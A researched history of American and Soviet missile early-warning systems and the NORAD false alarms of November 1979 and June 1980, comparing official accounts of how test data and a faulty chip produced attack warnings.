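# False alarms in nuclear warning systems, 1979–1995, and what they suggest about artificial intelligence

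## How did American and Soviet missile warning work?

A missile early-warning system is a network of satellites, radars, computers and command posts that detects ballistic missiles in flight and alerts a government before they land. During the Cold War, only the United States and the Soviet Union built such systems and gave them a prominent place in their nuclear planning, according to *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002). Between 1979 and 1995, the systems several times reported or suggested an attack that was not happening. Four of these false alarms had different causes. In 1979 simulated data appeared on live American screens, and in 1980 a computer chip failed. In 1983 sunlight set off a Soviet satellite system, and in 1995 a Norwegian research rocket set off a Russian alarm.

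All four incidents were false alarms, meaning warnings of attack when no attack was under way, whatever the cause. Experts still disagree about how dangerous they were, and a newer question is what a machine-learning system would have done with the same signals. Both questions are hard to answer without some idea of how the warning equipment worked and how few minutes it left for a decision.

### From launch to impact

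A ballistic missile burns its engines for the first few minutes, then coasts through space until its warheads fall back into the atmosphere. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which is launched from land, would take about 30 minutes to fly from the Soviet Union to the United States, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, an investigation by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980). A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) can start much closer to its target. *Strategic Command, Control, and Communications*, a Congressional Budget Office study (Hamre, Davison and Tarpgaard, 1981), puts the shortest Soviet missile flights at 15 minutes, and possibly less for targets on the American coast. Podvig gives 17 to 22 minutes for an SLBM aimed at Moscow.

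In a timeline of the present-day American system by the disarmament group Global Zero (2020), an infrared satellite detects an ICBM's hot exhaust plume about one minute after launch. Because the satellite detects the heat of the burning engine, it must spot the missile during the boost phase, which lasts four to seven minutes. The missile then coasts, and the next warning comes only when it rises into a radar's view.

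For Soviet ICBMs coming over the Arctic, that radar would be at one of the three stations of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), in Greenland, Alaska and England, which had a range of some 3,000 miles. In *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues (1975) put the warning time at close to 15 minutes from BMEWS and perhaps 27 from the satellites. On those numbers, up to 12 minutes could pass between the first satellite report and the first radar track. BMEWS would also give rough estimates of the number of warheads and the time and area of impact. Another radar would detect the missiles only in the last part of their flight.

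A submarine attack would leave less time for all of this. The satellites should still detect the launch, and a coastal radar called Pave Paws should detect the missile within minutes. The coastal radars that preceded Pave Paws could give only three to seven minutes of warning. Hart and Goldwater also pointed out that submarine-launched missiles could destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts, so the whole system might keep working for only a very short time.

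### Heat and echoes

American planners had a rule, called dual phenomenology, that two sensors using different physics should confirm an attack. Satellites detect heat, while radar sends out radio waves and detects their reflection from solid objects. Glare or a large fire can resemble a missile plume in the infrared, but it returns no radar echo along a missile's path. A dead rocket stage in orbit returns a good echo but has no plume for a satellite to detect.

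The rule helps because the probabilities of independent false alarms multiply, so two rarely occur together. Suppose, for illustration, that the satellites and the radars each produce one false alarm a year, that each alarm lasts ten minutes, and that the two kinds occur at unrelated times. A satellite alarm then overlaps a radar alarm only if it begins within ten minutes before or after it. This is a 20-minute window in a year of about 526,000 minutes, so the two should coincide roughly once in 26,000 years. Analysts at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas reasoned similarly when they called the chance of correlated false alarms from two such systems "infinitesimal". The National Security Archive (2019), a nongovernmental group that publishes declassified records, posted their study and noted that later analysts were not so certain.

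The rule depends on the two warnings being unrelated, and even separate sensors don't guarantee that. If the data from both pass through the same computer on the way to a commander, a fault in that computer can produce false warnings from both at once, and their false-alarm probabilities can no longer be multiplied. Following the rule also takes time, and a commander who waits for BMEWS to confirm a satellite report may use up 12 of his 27 minutes.

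The satellites compared each heat source with the infrared signatures of earlier Soviet launches, but other things in the atmosphere and on the ground produce similar signatures. Engineers could require a closer match to reduce false indications, but this would increase the risk of missing a real launch, perhaps of a missile type that no satellite had observed before. Hart and Goldwater described this balance as "a continuing problem". The designers tended to favour sensitivity and left people to identify the false indications.

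Radars had problems too. In 1960, a BMEWS radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack, which people quickly recognized as false, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Error rates varied widely by sensor type. According to a White House briefing paper from early in the Nixon administration, published by the National Security Archive, 50 percent of initial reports from one radar system were false, while the coming infrared satellites "may produce one false alarm per year".

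### Four command posts, three conferences

The American data went to four command posts. NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command, collected and assessed warning data inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and the land-based missiles, was based at Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska. The National Military Command Center (NMCC) was the Pentagon's command post, and an alternate center was at Fort Ritchie in Maryland.

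The satellites and Pave Paws sent their data directly to all four posts. All the other sensors, including BMEWS, reported only to NORAD, which analysed the data and passed the results on. NORAD also sent the other three posts its own analysis of any SLBM attack. A duty officer at SAC could therefore check NORAD's analysis of a submarine attack against data straight from the sensors, but for radar tracks of ICBMs he had only what NORAD sent him.

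NORAD processed its warning data on a computer system called 427M. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), describes the system's three main parts. One processed and displayed the warning data, another tracked objects in space, and the third, the communications segment, formatted and routed every message into and out of the mountain. GAO judged the communications segment the most critical part because it handled every message. It had two computers, one handling live data and the other serving as a backup. This kind of backup is good protection against a computer that stops, but it is much less useful when a computer keeps running and sends out wrong numbers, because nobody may realise that they need to switch.

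When ambiguous data appeared, the four command posts began a formal conference. The lowest level was the missile display conference. The posts held more than a thousand of these a year, most of them routine. Duty officers compared their data until the commander of NORAD judged whether a threat to North America existed.

If he thought a threat was possible, the next step was a threat assessment conference. This brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and could order preliminary measures to help American forces survive an attack. Such a conference could take place even when nothing had malfunctioned. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four SLBMs from the Kuril Islands as part of troop training, and the early flight path of one was consistent with an impact point in the United States. The sensors had detected the missile correctly, and the conference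 had to determine where it was going.

Only the highest level, the missile attack conference, brought in the president. When Hart and Goldwater reported in October 1980, nobody had ever convened one.

SAC could send crews to their bombers and have them start the engines on an early indication of attack, without waiting for the senior officers, because a bomber caught on the runway would be lost. During the 1960s SAC kept part of its fleet ready to take off within 15 minutes, a standard based on the warning time from BMEWS. Commanders could even launch bombers towards their targets on doubtful evidence and then call them back, under what SAC called positive control. Wainstein and colleagues stress that nobody could recall an ICBM once it had left its silo. Only the president could order an ICBM launch.

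### Launch on warning

The president would have had only part of the missiles' half-hour flight time to decide. Robert Gates, a National Security Council staff member who later directed the CIA, put the time at three to seven minutes in a memoir quoted by the National Security Archive. Bruce Blair, a former ICBM launch officer who became a leading critic of American nuclear procedures, put it at ten minutes at most, according to The Japan Times (2017). Officers first needed time to detect and assess the attack and to reach and brief the president, and American missiles needed time to get away after the decision. A 1975 study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, estimated that Minuteman missiles, the main American ICBMs, would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's order.

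Those few minutes matter so much because of a policy option called launch on warning, which means firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before the attacking warheads land. Launch under attack often means the same thing, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the two terms identically during the Cold War. Blair distinguished them in practice, saying that launch under attack required commanders to wait for confirmation that an attack was in progress, though they would not have waited for evidence of massive destruction.

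Launch on warning was attractive because missile silos could not move, and in the 1970s American officials worried that more accurate Soviet missiles with several warheads each would soon be able to destroy most of them in a first strike. Launching on warning was a cheap solution, since the Soviet warheads would hit empty silos. Soviet planners who expected this would have less reason to attack. Harold Brown, who became secretary of defense in 1977, had argued in 1970 that merely having the capability would make such an attack "a relatively risky and unattractive" choice. Shorter flight times increased the pressure to have the procedure ready in advance.

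The objection to launch on warning is that a false alarm could start a war. Paul Nitze, a veteran official and no dove, said in 1970 that it would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation in arms talks with the Soviet Union, asked his counterparts that year whether governments should fire missiles on a "possibly fallible reading of signals".

This dispute was partly about the quality of the sensors, but much of it was about whether the silos needed saving. Submarines at sea could survive a first strike and retaliate later, without relying on a warning. Robert McNamara, secretary of defense in the 1960s, reportedly said that he would rather build 10,000 Minuteman missiles, so that enough would survive, than launch on warning. People who think that surviving forces are enough to deter an attack have little reason to accept the risk of launching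 on warning, but those who think that the ICBMs are indispensable, for instance because only they can quickly hit Soviet missile bases, have to take the option more seriously.

The second group largely won, and the option entered the American war plan in the late 1970s. In the fall of 1979 William Odom, a military officer on the White House staff, argued for removing it because the warning systems were not good enough, but his superiors disregarded the advice. Ronald Reagan later directed that the United States should not rely on launch on warning "in an irrevocable manner", but should leave Soviet planners uncertain about what it would do. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, says launch under attack is still American policy and notes that checking for a false alarm uses up part of the half-hour. *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3* (Hayes, 2026) reports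 that the current early-warning instruction at US Strategic Command, which took over SAC's role in nuclear operations, still includes procedures for avoiding and managing errors.

### The Soviet system

The Soviet Union developed its missile warning system later than the United States and with more trouble. In August 1970 the military accepted its first two early-warning radars for service, one at Olenegorsk in the far northwest of Russia and the other at Skrunda in Latvia. Podvig infers from their locations that their main job was probably to support the missile defences around Moscow. The idea of an integrated system that could make launch on warning possible appeared only around 1972.

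The Soviet plan had the same logic as the American one. Satellites would detect launches by the heat of the exhaust, and radars around the edge of the country would detect approaching missiles and warheads, adding evidence based on different physics. The radars would also measure trajectories more accurately, which helps to estimate the size of an attack. Soviet engineers completed the basic radar network in two stages, in 1976 and January 1979. A third element, radars that bounced signals off the upper atmosphere to detect launches inside the United States, never worked well enough to play a significant part.

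The satellite system, called Oko ("eye"), had problems for years. Of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. The early satellites also carried explosives that destroyed them if they lost contact with the ground, and 11 of the first 31 were destroyed this way. Because the satellites watched American missile fields from an unusual angle, each could do so for only about six hours a day, so continuous coverage needed at least four. The military began limited operations in 1978, when no more than two satellites were working. By mid-1982 there were seven, and Oko went on combat duty that year, although its spacecraft and software still had faults.

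The satellites sent their images in real time to Serpukhov-15, a control centre about 70 kilometres southwest of Moscow that existed only to run them. Officers there watched only for ICBMs launched from bases in the United States. The designers had deliberately excluded submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) because they believed these alone did not seriously threaten Soviet strategic forces. Through the 1980s, an SLBM fired at the Soviet Union would therefore have appeared on radar with no satellite report to check it against. Second-generation satellites that could detect launches at sea began to go up only in 1991.

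Whether Moscow would ever have launched on warning from such a system remains disputed, but there is less doubt about the system's purpose. Podvig argues that, in practice, the Soviet military required it to detect an attack large enough to endanger the country's ability to strike back, but not to detect isolated launches or cover every possible launch site. The Soviet officers who saw five missiles reported in 1983 and the Russian officers who tracked a single rocket in 1995 were using equipment designed to detect a massive attack.

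## How did a simulated attack reach live warning screens in November 1979?

On 9 November 1979, the missile-warning screens inside Cheyenne Mountain showed a mass Soviet attack on the United States. The data came from a software test, and within minutes officers at several command posts had worked out that no missiles were in the air. The fullest account from the time is a top-secret report that Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, sent to President Jimmy Carter less than two weeks later. It survives with its White House cover notes as Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*. Brown timed events only by their interval from the first alarm, so any reconstruction has to rely on those intervals.

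### The first eight minutes

NORAD's computers were designed to pass warnings on automatically, and they sent this one to command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that it was false, and they began the procedures for responding to a mass raid. At the Pentagon, the NMCC's deputy director for operations convened a threat assessment conference.

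In less than a minute, officers at SAC and the NMCC noticed details that would have been impossible in a real attack. NORAD's own staff began to notice them after about a minute. Their display showed more than 200 SLBMs on the way, but only the data from NORAD's computers showed an attack. The radars that should have tracked the missiles were working normally and had detected nothing. The infrared satellites were also working normally and showed no launches, which SAC and the NMCC could check in their own direct satellite data.

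Brown wrote that the conference judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, a short history note, the test data went out for three minutes, and eight minutes passed before NORAD stated its confidence that no strategic attack was under way. Neither source explains the difference between six minutes and eight. They may have counted from different moments, or the conference may have decided before NORAD gave its formal assessment.

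According to a National Security Archive headline, NORAD concluded after the same eight minutes that an "attack was underway". This third version is harder to accept because, by Brown's account, the conference had already dismissed the threat by then. Most likely, the word "no" dropped out somewhere between the original record and the headline.

Either figure is a short time for officers who had to compare data from several places. But in a real submarine attack, eight minutes of checking could have taken more than half of the missiles' flight time.

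### What took off

NORAD alerted its interceptor forces and ten fighters took off, according to the National Security Archive. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, a modified Boeing 747 from which the president could direct a nuclear war, also took off, leaving Andrews Air Force Base near Washington without the president or the secretary of defense on board.

American diplomats later briefed the NATO allies from a State Department cable, *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979). The cable says that the fighters had taken off because of an earlier alert, that they carried no nuclear weapons, and that commanders recalled them within a few minutes. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, found that there had been no earlier alert.

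Brown assured Carter that nobody had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert level of any American nuclear force. Several later accounts disagree. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) says missile crews were on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says bomber and missile forces were on "full alert". *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, by the Air Force writer Smith, makes the strongest claim, that military command centers notified the president, American nuclear forces began to posture, and the Soviet Union responded in kind.

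Brown's version is more credible. He was reporting to the president within days, and although he had reasons to be reassuring, many people would have witnessed an alert at SAC's bases. SAC did send bomber crews to start their engines during a false alarm in June 1980, so later writers may have merged the two events. When Senator Gary Hart visited NORAD that December, he asked why nobody had told Carter or Brown during the November alarm. The officers briefing him answered that they had seen "a very high probability" of a false warning almost from the start.

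If officers doubted the warning within a minute, it is unclear why ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off. The planes may have been on their way before the doubts spread, but Brown did not say in what order these events happened. He did tell Carter that the Pentagon was reviewing the procedures for launching both kinds of aircraft.

### 250, 1,400 or 2,200 missiles

Published accounts differ widely on how many missiles the screens showed. Brown's figure of more than 200 covers only submarine-launched ballistic missiles, while the National Security Archive gives a figure of 1,400. Both figures could be right if the other simulated missiles were intercontinental ballistic missiles, or if the count rose as the scenario ran, but neither source gives a breakdown.

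The other two numbers come from Robert Gates's 1996 memoir. Gates describes a night-time call in which Odom told Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. In a second call, Odom raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute away from phoning Carter when Odom rang again with the news that no other sensors had picked up a launch.

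The figure of 250 would fit Brown's count of SLBMs, but 2,200 does not fit anything in the 1979 documents. Gates was retelling what Brzezinski had told him, and the date of the call is disputed. Kimball places it on 3 June 1980. The June alarm came from a fault that turned zeros into twos in NORAD's messages, and such a fault would produce numbers like 2,200. So the figures of 200-odd and 1,400 can probably both be accepted for November 1979, while 2,200 may well come from the June 1980 alarm.

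### The wrong tape

The popular explanation is that a NORAD staffer mistakenly put an exercise tape into a live computer. Newspapers reported this, relying on Pentagon briefings. Gates repeats the story, Wright says a technician inserted a training tape, and UPI (2019) describes a missile launch drill that NORAD's systems registered as a real attack.

According to the National Security Archive, software that simulated a Soviet attack was running to test NORAD's 427M computers when it was "inexplicably transferred into the regular warning display". A State Department cable mentions a "test tape" and a recorded scenario, but the operators were not holding a drill. The simulation was working as intended until its output appeared on the wrong screens.

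Nobody ever established how the simulated attack reached the live screens. NORAD set up a review board modeled on an aircraft accident investigation, and its commander, General James Hartinger, sent the results to the Air Force chief of staff in March 1980. Hartinger (1980) wrote that after four months of work the board could not replicate the "precise mode of failure" of the Message Generator Recorder. He left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both. Smith offers a more definite explanation, that the testers meant to use an off-line backup system but ran the scenario on the operational one. That may be what happened, but Hartinger's investigators, who had access to the equipment, did not reach that conclusion.

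The remedy depends on which account is right. If a technician used the wrong tape, the remedy is better labels or closer supervision. If test data can reach the live display by a route that experts cannot find, careful technicians are not enough, and the safest course is to run tests on a separate computer.

A test scenario is also especially hard to recognise as false because engineers design it to look like a real attack, while glare or a stray radar echo resembles a missile only by accident. A classifier that judged only NORAD's display would probably have called it an attack too. People recognised the warning as false by checking other sources of data.

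### One system for testing and for war

The history of 427M, which the GAO set out in its 1981 report, largely explains why NORAD was testing software on the computers it used to watch for a Soviet attack.

NORAD began planning the system as soon as Cheyenne Mountain opened in 1966, to meet the needs of the 1980s. In 1970 the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff directed NORAD to use the standard computers and software of the Worldwide Military Command and Control System, a network meant to serve the whole military. The computers were poorly suited to missile warning. Their software was not designed for real-time work, in which a computer must process data as fast as it arrives, so programmers had to write complicated extra routines to make it respond in time. This work cost NORAD nearly $3 million a year, almost a quarter of its software budget. The computers also lacked capacity, and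 NORAD had to postpone 49 missile-warning requirements with no date set.

427M was also poorly managed. By 1975 eight contractors were working on it under four Air Force contract offices, only one of them at NORAD. The main program office was in Massachusetts. NORAD's commander asked three times for the office or its manager to move to Colorado, without success. In 1977 an independent review group recommended a single contracting manager, but the Massachusetts office rejected the idea. NORAD took over all the contracts in September 1979, two months before the false alarm.

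By the time of GAO's report, the system consisted of 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions. Its first operational milestone had slipped from 1976 to November 1981, and the program was $80 million to $100 million over budget. So in November 1979, 427M was still in development, but it was also the system that would have warned of a nuclear attack. Its programmers needed to test how it behaved under the load of a mass raid, and they had no separate, equivalent system to test on.

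NORAD officers told Hart that before the alarm they had recommended an "isolated" auxiliary computer for testing, but the request had failed for "lack of funds". After the alarm, NORAD got an off-site test facility for $16 million, a fifth of the lowest estimate of 427M's cost overrun.

GAO traced the delays to the fragmented management and the computers imposed on NORAD, but attributed the false alarms to procedural errors and software design. It found no evidence that the government's rules for buying computers had caused either problem. Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's research chief, took much the same position at the House Committee on Government Operations' *Hearing on the Failures of the North American Air Defense Command's Attack Warning Systems* (1981), though he conceded that NORAD had bought the standard computers under orders. The delays probably still mattered indirectly, because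 much of the development testing would have been over by 1979 if 427M had been ready in 1976. GAO did not make this argument, but its dates support it.

Brown told Carter in November 1979 that the Pentagon had made a recurrence impossible. Nobody was to connect the test computer to the main system again without coordinating it in advance and warning everyone concerned. The claim was bold, since NORAD was still trying to reproduce the fault, and it proved wrong in less than four months. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes two more cases, on successive days in March 1980, in which test data entered the system as real.

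On 5 March, engineers were running simulations at a Pave Paws radar that was not yet in service when its computer matched a simulated target to a real one and sent the result to NORAD. The next day's test involved a satellite ground station in Australia. All participants had 72 hours' notice, special lights marked the test in NORAD's command center, and the users were on an open telephone line. Staff at the satellite data center then told an operator in Australia to throw a switch. The switch ended up in the wrong position, and the test data went out as real. NORAD held missile display conferences on both days, and no forces reacted.

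In the second case, the test data still got through, but under Brown's rule everyone who saw it had been told about the test in advance.

### Brezhnev's message

The press reported the false alarm within days, and the Soviet leadership read the coverage. Leonid Brezhnev sent Carter a secret message through his ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin. The full text is attached to Secretary of State Cyrus Vance's evening report to Carter, dated 13 November. Vance (1979) wrote that Dobrynin had come by "today", though some later accounts give the 14th.

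Brezhnev called the false signal "fraught with a tremendous danger" and wrote that errors in such matters must be excluded, "not 99, but all 100 per cent". He was most troubled by reports that nobody had informed Carter, the secretary of defense or any other responsible official. He wrote that the world could find itself "on the brink of a precipice" without the knowledge of America's leaders.

He learned this from the American press, which got it from the Pentagon. NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979) summarises an early report in which defense officials described the alert as "insufficiently urgent" to warrant notifying top government or military officials. They presumably meant to reassure people, but to a government targeted by American missiles, the statement suggested that American officers could send up fighters and a nuclear command post without telling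 the president.

Officials in Washington disagreed about whether Brezhnev was sincere. Odom wanted a sharp reply. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, a note to Brzezinski, he called the message "an opening shot in a propaganda campaign" and pointed out that the Soviet news agency TASS had taken the same line in public. NATO was to decide on 12 December whether to deploy new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe, and Odom feared that Moscow would use the incident to bring antinuclear protesters into the streets.

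Marshall Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the Soviet concern was reasonable. In a memo of 16 November from the State Department (1979), he asked whether Americans would not be concerned to learn of a similar false alert in the Soviet Union, with a dozen planes scrambling. He added that such false alerts were not rare and that the "complacency" about handling them disturbed him. He called the proposed reply "kindergarten" stuff and asked why it had to be so "gratuitously snotty". His own draft described the Soviet concern as understandable and agreed that there should be no errors, but also defended the American safeguards, which had worked.

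Brown's main finding was that people had caught the mistake before it could do serious harm. He concluded that the system was "fundamentally sound", though he admitted that 427M still had bugs. Shulman did not dispute the finding, but he worried about how often people would have to catch such mistakes and how used to it they were becoming. The two March incidents partly support both men, since test data leaked out twice in two days and officers recognised it within minutes each time.

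According to the National Security Archive, Vance approved the sharp version of the reply to Brezhnev by mistake and disliked it, but did not want to reopen the matter. A fairly junior State Department official delivered it to the Soviet embassy on 4 December. In it, the United States called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American strategic forces were under "reliable control". Later that month the Soviet embassy answered that the reply was not satisfactory, and that Moscow had written out of "profound and natural concern" and was not seeking a polemic.

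## How did a failed chip produce attack warnings in 1980?

On 28 May, 3 June and 6 June 1980, NORAD's computers sent other command posts warnings of Soviet missiles that did not exist. Harold Brown described the three incidents to President Carter in a memo of 7 June, *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980). He wrote that a failure in the computer hardware or software had caused them, rather than improper testing as in the November alarm, and that they had further weakened his confidence in the system. Investigators eventually blamed a single chip that cost 46 cents.

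The chip probably failed, but its failure could produce an attack warning only because of how NORAD had designed its messages. The failure also does not easily explain everything that appeared on the screens.

### A warning of zero missiles

NORAD constantly sent messages to SAC, the NMCC, the alternate center in Maryland and the Canadian headquarters in Ottawa to check that its lines to them were working. If it had used the lines only during an attack, one could have been dead for months before anyone noticed. The messages, which Hart and Goldwater describe as filler, had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the numbers of SLBMs and ICBMs.

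Test messages in the same format as real warnings used the same equipment, so they gave some assurance that a real warning would get through. But the shared format also meant that a routine line check differed from a report of a nuclear attack by only a few digits.

NORAD's main computer analysed the data from the satellites and radars, then passed the results to a minicomputer called a communications multiplexer. The multiplexer formatted the results as messages and sent them to the command posts, where displays showed them automatically. Each channel of the NORAD system had its own minicomputer, and the faulty one served channel B. With no missiles in the air, it should have sent a string of zeros, but it replaced some of them with 2s. The errors were random, so the wrong digits went to different command posts at different times and appeared in different parts of the message.

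If the space for SLBMs should read 000, a 2 in the last place makes the display show two missiles, and a 2 in the first place makes it show 200. Two wrong digits can make 220, and a four-digit space can go from 0000 to 2000 or 2020. On 3 June, the count on SAC's display rose from 2 to 200 in 18 seconds. This would look to an officer like the start of a mass attack, but the computer had only put the same wrong digit two places further to the left.

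If each digit in a four-digit space must be 0 or 2, only 15 false counts are possible, from 2 to 2,222. Gates's story of the night-time calls includes one of them, 2,200, although no official account of June 1980 reports that display. His other number, 250, is not one of the 15 because it contains a 5.

The false numbers never appeared at NORAD, because data reached its own screens by a route that bypassed the multiplexer. NORAD's staff had no display of the data they were sending to everyone else, and SAC's officers could not see NORAD's screens. When SAC's officers asked about the missiles on their screen, NORAD's officers looked at their own screen, which was correct, and answered that there were none.

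Because the multiplexer handled the counts of both SLBMs and ICBMs, one fault could corrupt both.

A simple check on the messages might have caught the error. Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, noted that the system used none of the standard methods of detecting errors in these messages. GAO also blamed insufficient software checks of outgoing warnings. One basic method is to add up the digits of a message and send the total with it. A message of zeros would carry the total 0. If a chip then changed 000 to 200, the receiving computer would get a total of 2 instead of 0 and reject the message. But the total must be calculated before the message reaches the faulty chip. If the multiplexer had corrupted the digits before adding them up, the total sent would also have been 2 and the false warning would have passed the check.

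### Three alarms in ten days

Three official accounts give most of the detail. Brown wrote his memo within a day of the last incident. Captain Victor Budura of NORAD prepared talking points, *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), on 21 July. Hart and Goldwater published their investigation in October.

The accounts record times differently. Hart and Goldwater put the first warning of 3 June at about 2:26 a.m. Eastern Daylight Time, while Budura gives 0525. His entries for 6 June appear to be in Greenwich time, but 0525 Greenwich time on 3 June would have been 1:25 a.m. in Washington, about an hour too early to match Hart and Goldwater. Brown gave only intervals from the first false display. In the timeline below, the hour on 3 June comes from Hart and Goldwater, and most of the minutes come from Budura or from Brown's intervals. Budura's times for 6 June are converted from Greenwich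 time.

| Eastern Daylight Time | What happened | Where the accounts differ |
|---|---|---|
| **28 May** | SAC's display shows 2,020 missiles for six seconds. The alternate center's shows 9,000 for about as long. Nobody alerts any forces. | Brown's memo has the displays appearing at nearly the same time, Budura at different times. Hart and Goldwater do not mention this date. |
| **3 June**, 2:21 a.m. | The NMCC's display shows missiles classed as non-threatening. | Only Budura has this. |
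| 2:25 | SAC's display shows two SLBMs, then 200. | Hart and Goldwater say 2:26. Only they report that SAC then called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. |
| 2:27 | SAC sends its alert crews to their aircraft to start engines. | Hart and Goldwater add that SAC soon had the engines shut down. Brown's memo omits this. |
| 2:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 ICBMs, supposedly detected by the BMEWS radars. | Only Brown's memo gives the number and the interval. |
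| 2:37 | The NMCC's display shows 200 SLBMs. | Again, the number and the interval come from Brown's memo. |
| 2:39 | The NMCC's duty officer convenes a missile display conference. NORAD assesses the data as false. | Brown's memo adds a display of 220 ICBMs that had all "already impacted", and mentions NORAD's assessment only later. |
| about 2:43 | NORAD turns off its output, and the false displays stop. | Only Budura has this. |
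| 2:49 | The duty officer convenes a threat assessment conference. | The accounts suggest different reasons, discussed below. |
| 2:51 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off. | Hart and Goldwater place the takeoff after NORAD's final confirmation that there was no threat, Budura shortly before it. |
| 2:57 | The conference ends. SAC ends its alert a minute later. | The accounts agree on the order, and the times fit the intervals in Brown's memo. |
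| **6 June**, 3:49 p.m. | SAC's display shows 2,000 ICBMs. Seconds later the NMCC's shows 6 missiles and the alternate center's 2,020. | Hart and Goldwater say 3:38. |
| 3:51 | SAC's crews start engines again. The NMCC convenes a missile display conference. | GAO lists a threat assessment conference for this date. |
| 3:53 | The conference ends, after NORAD has reported no attack. | Hart and Goldwater say only "within minutes". |
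| 4:03 | The false displays stop. | Only Budura gives a time. |
| 4:06 | SAC ends its alert. | The interval of 17 minutes comes from Brown's memo. |

GAO was almost certainly wrong about the second conference on 6 June. In the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, Odom told Brzezinski that officers had contained the alarm below that level.

Borning's account, written for computer scientists, differs more from the official accounts. He says that the bomber crews started their engines only after the Pentagon's display had shown missiles, and that the alert of 3 June ended after three minutes and 12 seconds. Brown and Budura both say it lasted more than half an hour. Borning may have been counting only up to an early stand-down at SAC, but he does not explain the figure.

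None of the accounts explains why a display showed 220 missiles that had already landed. The filler may have had zeros in other spaces too, such as the time left before impact. A message with 220 missiles and 0 minutes remaining would then describe an attack that was already over.

### Engines and aircraft

SAC's duty controller did not have to believe the warning to act on it. Brown explained why in a second memo to Carter (Brown 1980, in *False Missile Alerts*). In the 1950s and 1960s SAC had kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air. By 1980 the bombers waited on the ground, so SAC had to raise their readiness on any indication of missiles, "however unlikely" the warning might later prove.

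About 100 B-52 crews received the order on 3 June, according to Borning. Tanker and command aircraft crews also went to their planes. SAC's commander then had them shut down their engines and stay on board, according to a fact sheet that Carter read on 5 June. No SAC bomber taxied or took off.

The president's airborne command post at Andrews Air Force Base taxied into position for takeoff. By then, the warnings of submarine-launched missiles had disappeared from the consoles at the National Military Command Center, and the senior watch officer told the crew to hold. During the November 1979 false alarm, the same kind of aircraft had taken off.

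Pacific Command's equivalent, an aircraft called Blue Eagle, did take off and stayed up for several hours. Brown told Carter that Pacific Command launched the plane when the threat assessment conference convened, so the immediate reason is fairly clear, although the National Security Archive says the reasons "remain mysterious". It is harder to explain why the conference took place at all.

### The conference at 2:49

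By 2:49 there was less reason for a higher conference than at any earlier point in the alarm. NORAD had already assessed the data as false, and by Budura's timeline no false display had appeared for about six minutes. Hart and Goldwater say every command post was convinced the data were wrong, and that the NMCC's duty officer convened the conference "as a way of terminating the incident" and making sure everyone knew there was no threat.

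The higher conference was probably not convened only to announce that nothing was happening. NORAD's commander could have ended the lower conference himself, and three days later officers ended another conference at that level within a couple of minutes. Convening a higher one was an odd way to rule out an attack, and it led to an aircraft taking off.

Brown's memo suggests another motive for the upgrade. In his account, the upgrade and the request for a NORAD assessment came together, after the display of 220 missiles that had supposedly landed. The duty officer may have wanted a formal judgment from NORAD and thought an answer in the lower conference was not enough. Odom, who listened in, described the call as "eerie", according to the National Security Archive.

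Budura records a detail that could support a third explanation. NORAD's output was off from about 2:43 until 2:49, when the threat assessment conference began. Next to his entry for that conference, he notes an attempt "to duplicate situation". Somebody may have been trying to bring the false display back to find its source. If so, the higher-level conference might have been a precaution while the output was back on, but the note is so short that this is little more than a guess.

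Hart and Goldwater also noticed "an air of confusion" after officers had decided that the data were wrong. The officers had checklists for an attack, but they seem to have had much less guidance on what to do if the system kept showing an attack after they had stopped believing it.

### The second attempt

After the alarm of 3 June, NORAD added software that was supposed to recognise the error and interrupt the transmission. It also returned its computers to the configuration they had been in that night. Hart and Goldwater say NORAD did this to reproduce the error and find the equipment responsible.

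The error came back on 6 June. The new software did not immediately identify it, the false numbers went out to the other command posts, and SAC's crews ran to their planes again. Brown told Carter that the software had failed, but in his memo the next day he did not mention that NORAD had been trying to make the fault recur.

It was a reasonable way to look for an intermittent fault, but it was risky on live warning lines. The November false alarm had shown that engineers should run tests on a separate computer. NORAD's facility for this did not begin operating until the end of September 1980, so in June its engineers were still experimenting on the system that would have reported a real attack.

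SAC's response to the second alarm is also harder to defend than its response to the first. After the first alarm, SAC, NORAD and the NMCC had set up a telephone connection so that officers could override false computer warnings by voice. The line was already in use on 6 June, and SAC knew that NORAD's computers had produced a false attack warning three days earlier. Even so, the klaxon sounded two minutes after the first false numbers appeared. SAC stayed on alert for 13 minutes after the conference ended, until shortly after the last false numbers disappeared.

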